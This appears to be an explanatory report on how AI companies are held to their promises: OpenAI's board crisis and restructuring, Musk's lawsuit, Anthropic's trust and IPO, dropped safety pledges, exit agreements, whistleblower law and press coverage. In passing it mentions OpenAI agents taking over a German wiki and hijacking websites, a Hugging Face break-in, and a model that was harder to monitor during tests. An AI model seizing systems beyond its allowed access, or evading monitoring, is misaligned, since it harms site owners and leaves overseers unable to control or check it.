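Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

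OpenAI had described the board's legal powers accurately, but the board could not use them against the wishes of the staff and investors on whom the company depended. The law professor Jesse Fried described the opposite danger to Fortune, citing the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever. He complained that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

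On a podcast in May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the dismissed directors, gave examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI had said earlier that he held the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it. The board's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal.

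The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review for the new directors, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. After examining more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the removal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about safety, finances or statements to investors. The old directors' only public accusation was that Altman had not been candid with the board, and the summary did not say whether this was true. OpenAI hired the firm and decided what to publish, so the summary is much weaker evidence than the full findings would be.

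The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining Altman's internal communications as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had misled investors. The SEC does not appear to have announced a result, and the lack of an announcement does not show whether OpenAI misled them.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring, and its first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

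After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Critics had petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. In a letter to him that May, OpenAI (2025) argued that their case rested on a false account of the facts and wrote that the company "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board had failed, probably because they could take OpenAI to court and did not depend on its staff or investors. They also acted before OpenAI restructured. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 both allowed a revised plan under which the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls.

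The California Attorney General (2025) recorded OpenAI's commitments in a signed agreement:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
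- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit will give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The three-week notice period would give Bonta time to go to court, but it does not give him a veto. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares that carry its control. And the two boards may overlap heavily. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board, but the others can serve on both boards and would then be supervising themselves.

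OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require it to publish the safety committee's decisions. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the committee, which can stop a release, has ever considered doing so.

Bonta's office also wrote that it was "expressly and solely relying upon" information and assurances from OpenAI. Auditors and investors made the same mistake with Wirecard and Theranos. Jennings reduced the danger by hiring her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal. Bonta reduced it too, by making his agreement not to object conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so concealing one would have put the restructuring at risk. He has since sued OpenAI over its safety claims.

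### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended. At the trial in 2026, his lawyer told jurors that the two men "stole a charity", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after starting a competitor.

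The lawsuit revealed private records that no regulator had published. In a November 2017 journal entry, Brockman worried about telling Musk that the founders were committed to a nonprofit. If they switched to a for-profit form three months later, he wrote, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the journal selectively, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. OpenAI created its for-profit arm 16 months after the entry.

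Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman. In pretrial testimony, he said he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also said that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the technology chief, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

The journal is good evidence of Brockman's doubts in 2017, and the memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023. Neither shows that OpenAI deceived its donors, and the court never decided whether it had. After a three-week trial, the jurors took less than two hours to conclude that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

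The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" (Michigan Public, 2026) for the jury's finding, which concerned only the date. Jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

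Musk had three years to sue, Fortune (2026) reported, so his August 2024 suit was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm more than two years before that date. This kind of time limit favours a company that moves away from a promise slowly and in public, because the harm may seem too small to sue over until the deadline has passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is another reason public officials are better placed than donors to police such promises.

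### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic announced that a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company would elect a growing share of its directors, reaching a majority within four years. At first the trust could choose one director out of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic called the trust an experiment and disclosed that "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

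Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority, so readers of the announcement could not tell how easily investors could remove the trust's powers. If the threshold had been 70% and a few investors had held that much stock, they could have done so whenever they disliked the trust's decisions. At 95%, this would have been almost impossible.

Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's governance arrangement in its charter, which is a public record in Delaware. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) examined the charter in early October 2026 and found that it let the trust elect four of seven directors and gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust. Loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was private, as was a voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors. The trust's rules were still undisclosed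 two weeks later, when Anthropic was already courting investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, more than a year before Anthropic's deadline. But one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, so in early October its appointees held only three of the six filled seats, and loops noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. Anthropic had kept its promise about the trust's rights, but the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors.

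Anthropic's S-1 made the division of power much clearer.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors |
| T (one share) | The trust | Election of four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
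| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

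The founders' extra votes were new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan about two months before the filing, and The Information later reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. Anthropic had not promised in 2023 that its founders would never gain such control, and it disclosed the change before selling shares to the public. On that evidence, the new share class was lawful and not a misrepresentation, although it gave the founders a much bigger role than readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected.

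Mowshowitz read the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees might refuse to go along with the founders, but they are not an independent check because they work for a company that two of the founders run. Anthropic said it planned for changes to the structure to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust's share passed to someone else, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

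The trust cannot veto a risky model directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. It therefore has to work mainly through the directors it picks. Its trustees choose their own successors after notifying the board's nominations committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but the trust's control over the board exempts Anthropic from that rule. KSL reported that the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

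Anthropic described the trust on the cover of its S-1 as "intended to operate" with experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist. None is known mainly for research on AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Still, the wording is hard to call misleading, because it describes an aim and investors could look up the trustees' backgrounds.

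### OpenAI's computing pledge

Dropping a voluntary pledge is usually a lawful change of policy, unless the company never meant to keep the pledge or kept advertising it afterwards. Proving what executives intended requires internal records, so outsiders can often show that a company broke a pledge but not that it lied.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI smarter than humans. Ten months later, the leaders of the team doing this work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

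Whether the 1% to 2% share alleged in Florida's lawsuit would break the promise depends partly on how the promise is read. OpenAI has put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts in 2024. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts, which is about 7% of the 2024 capacity and far more than Florida says the team received. But if OpenAI meant a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, that would be 0.01 gigawatts a year, or less than 2% of the 2024 capacity.

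The second reading is implausible, and few people would have understood the pledge that way in 2023. Leike's complaint and press reports from the time make it likely that OpenAI fell short of the pledge. No public evidence shows that its leaders intended to break the pledge when they made it.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

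The original policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic disclosed the change by publishing the new version. Critics can fairly object that the old promise mattered most in the situation Kaplan described, when keeping it would make Anthropic lose its position in a race. Customers and employees who chose Anthropic because of the pledge had no way to enforce it.

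In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by certain sophisticated insiders. The company recorded this in the policy's list of changes. When a developer says it has met its own standard, readers need to check which version it means and when that standard last changed.

### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

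Google and xAI were among the companies that signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Missed deadlines are among the easiest broken promises to detect, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its safety report.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. In an open letter that August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. They disagreed mostly about whether a model that the public can use has been "released" if its maker calls it an experiment.

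xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not produce it until August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a system card, then published one about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That could have been true, but nobody outside could check it without the results.

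OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. All three developers were interpreting voluntary commitments whose key terms they could largely define themselves. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that repeated xAI's six-week delay could now face a penalty.

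## What do journalists and insiders bring to light?

Anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its safety report, but outsiders can't read a company's contracts or internal messages unless someone discloses them. Reporters can't compel disclosure, so they rely on employees who talk, leaked documents, records that courts make public, and comparisons between a company's statements.

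An employee can explain what happened inside a company but may misremember it or hold a grudge, so careful reporters look for a second witness and ask the company to respond. California law generally bars the state's judges from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but Congress has never passed an equivalent law for federal courts.

Leaked documents are usually stronger evidence because they preserve the exact words and the company can say whether they are genuine, but the person who leaks them still chooses which pages to share.

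Court filings can contain records that reporters could not have obtained, such as an OpenAI founder's journal in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They also contain arguments from one side. In that case, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025).

Watchdog groups sometimes combine legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, as two nonprofits did in "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) described. Such collections are convenient, but readers may count one witness twice if a news story and a lawsuit both rely on the same former employee.

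### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the Vox story *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million.

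These terms made former employees' silence misleading. An outsider who noticed that few of them criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote in a post quoted by *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

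Piper then published leaked company documents. One was a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to an extract published by the blogger Hasnain. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023. Those documents gave an OpenAI holding company broad power over former employees' equity.

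Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested Altman did know. His signature proves only that he approved documents containing the power. He may not have read the clause or known that staff were using it as a threat. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, so some senior people knew before Vox published. In a declaration filed with the twelve employees' brief, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, alleged that Altman had lied about what he knew. No court has ruled on that allegation.

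Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, though apparently without threatening vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the clauses in July 2024, after a public complaint. He said former employees were free to disclose the agreements and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

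That same month, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC about other restrictions. They alleged that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from using agreements that impede people from reporting to the agency. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any result from the OpenAI complaint.

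### Two disclosures about Meta

In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Researchers and reporters noticed in the small print that Meta had tested an "experimental" version tuned for conversation rather than the model it had released. LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

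The small print makes it hard to call Meta's claim plainly false, but most readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He had left to start his own company and was no longer defending Meta's reputation, but outsiders had already established that the score came from a different version of the model.

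In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages inconsistent with its policies, although its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Outsiders could not have learned of the rule from Meta's public statements.

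### The law protecting insiders

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law. If an AI company cut the testing of a powerful model from six weeks to one, and no statute or published promise required the longer period, these laws might not protect an employee who reported the change, even though the change was dangerous.

In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff wrote in an open letter that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their appeal, and VentureBeat printed the letter. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism, set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish employees who go public after other channels fail.

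The laws below address parts of the problem.

| Law | What an insider can report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to investigate | None |
| SEC whistleblower programme | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million |
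| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited circumstances | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | A breach of federal law, a security flaw, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | None |

SB 53 addresses this gap by protecting some reports of lawful conduct. It forbids contracts that prevent employees from making these reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

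But SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant or a salesperson who found a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws. The danger an employee reports must also meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which excludes many serious problems.

The SEC's programme offers much more money. By September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It can cover safety claims if a company used them to mislead investors, and an employee doesn't have to work on safety to qualify. Suppose an employee thinks a report has a 10% chance of leading to a $20 million penalty. An award of 20% would be $4 million, so the report is worth $400,000 on average. An employee who holds $2 million of the company's shares may still hesitate, because exposing the company could greatly reduce their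 value.

Protection against dismissal also depends on whether a company is listed. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report suspected securities fraud to a manager, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. Employees of unlisted companies such as OpenAI generally have to report to the SEC before federal securities law protects them from retaliation.

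EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it extends to contractors and former employees. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. Someone who reports to an authority may go public if it does not respond adequately within the deadline, normally three months. An imminent danger to the public can justify going public immediately. It is less clear how far these rules protect an employee in San Francisco.

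Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect both employees and contractors throughout the United States. A worker who won a case could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

Except for the EU directive, these laws offer little protection to someone who talks to a reporter or an outside safety group. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock explained that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside groups. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a careless disclosure could help someone steal or misuse a model. But reports to an authority help only if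 the authority understands them and acts.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

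OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called this a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publish the details. The company also did not link the dismissals to contact with METR in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

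The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the only reason he heard, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.

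Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still writing rules for the METR investigation while it was under way. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had kept his managers informed, and that Wang had told the executive within minutes of opening the email. They also denied being the source of The Information's September story about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor.

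According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly examined the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Automatic deletion could conceal a leak, but many people who handle sensitive information also use it as a precaution. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

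Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job in good faith. If so, it would matter whether OpenAI enforced the rule as strictly against people who weren't raising safety concerns. No neutral party has published a review of the evidence, and METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* described a dispute over the company's economic research, which OpenAI said it had expanded. These accounts come from people who left on bad terms, so they justify investigation but do not prove a pattern.

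The three researchers warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. In an internal memo shared with NPR, an OpenAI research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators. But if employees can't tell which conduct OpenAI punished, cautious ones may avoid METR altogether, even if OpenAI never intended that.

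A chilling effect is hard to measure because people who decide to keep quiet rarely say so. Before the dismissals, disagreement at OpenAI was unusually open. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, fear might be one explanation, though some employees might have changed their minds.

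### Limits of the press

Reporters rely on AI companies for interviews, early access to products and answers to questions, which may discourage harsh coverage. In a study for Oxford's Reuters Institute, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined 760 British articles about AI. Nearly 60% centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study suggests that companies decide much of what the press covers about AI, though it predates ChatGPT and does not show that reliance on companies made the articles wrong.

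Many publishers also earn money from AI companies by licensing their articles. Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, one week after Vox published the leaked exit documents. The *Financial Times* also has a deal with OpenAI, as does News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and whose deal is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* has the opposite conflict of interest, because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023.

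No well-known study has shown that these licensing deals change coverage. The *Journal*'s report on the dismissals shows that a deal does not prevent critical stories, but no one can count the stories a newspaper chose not to pursue. Research on advertising is mixed. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend their advertisers' funds, but found no such bias at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that regularly advertised with them. A good study of AI deals would track how publishers covered the same incidents before and after signing, and compare them with publishers that never signed.

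Few reporters can assess both a model's tests and a company's accounts. The confusion over Anthropic's $5 billion court figure and OpenAI's three different loss figures shows how easily headlines omit technical differences. Miller's study of accounting fraud also found that the press preferred cases that were cheaper to investigate.

Paywalls limit who reads the best reporting. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only about 18% of people across 20 mostly rich countries paid for online news. The rest often read summaries on other sites, which may leave out later corrections. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, stated as fact that OpenAI had dissolved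 the team.

Two days after the date on the OECD entry, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied splitting up the team but did not dispute that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biological risk. The disagreement may be mostly about whether a team still exists after its duties move elsewhere.

The press has also been both too kind and too harsh to Builder.ai. In 2023, *Fast Company* ranked it among the most innovative AI companies, four years after the *Wall Street Journal* questioned its use of AI. When Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, many outlets repeated a claim that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, interviewed former employees and found that this was false. The company did employ many engineers, but it had also built real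 AI tools. There was much stronger evidence that it had overstated its revenue.

### From exposure to remedy

Publishing a fact does not oblige a company to fix anything. The table shows what happened after several disclosures about AI companies.

| What came out | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Former employees and leaked documents | OpenAI dropped the terms; the SEC has announced no result |
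| Meta's Llama 4 score, 2025 | Researchers and reporters read the small print | LMArena retested the model and changed its rules; no known penalty |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Leaked document | Meta deleted the passages and later restricted teenagers' chats |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a German wiki, 2026 | Independent researchers | OpenAI accepted that it needed clearer disclosure standards |
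| Warnings inside OpenAI about monitoring, 2026 | News report | Questions from members of Congress |

The quickest remedies took little money or effort. OpenAI lost little money by deleting a clause it said it had never used, and Meta only had to remove a few passages from a document. OpenAI's staff also had a personal interest in the exit terms, which put pressure on the company from inside. OpenAI's response went beyond the original complaint. The Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after the press reports.

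Letters from legislators have achieved less. In September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the hijacked websites and about reports that OpenAI had restricted outside auditing, calling the evidence a matter of "serious alarm" (Blumenthal, 2026). Representative Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security incidents, and his office said both replies fell short (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party generally controls that power, and Casar's party was in the minority.

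Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again on 29 October, asking Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information and sending 11 sets of questions. They also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reported that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to Casar.

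The warnings could matter more in California's lawsuit over OpenAI's claims about its monitoring. If they were as specific as the *Times* described, they would help show that executives knew of a weakness while the company was telling people its oversight was strong. The state can question the two employees under oath, while the newspaper had to rely on what its sources were willing to share.
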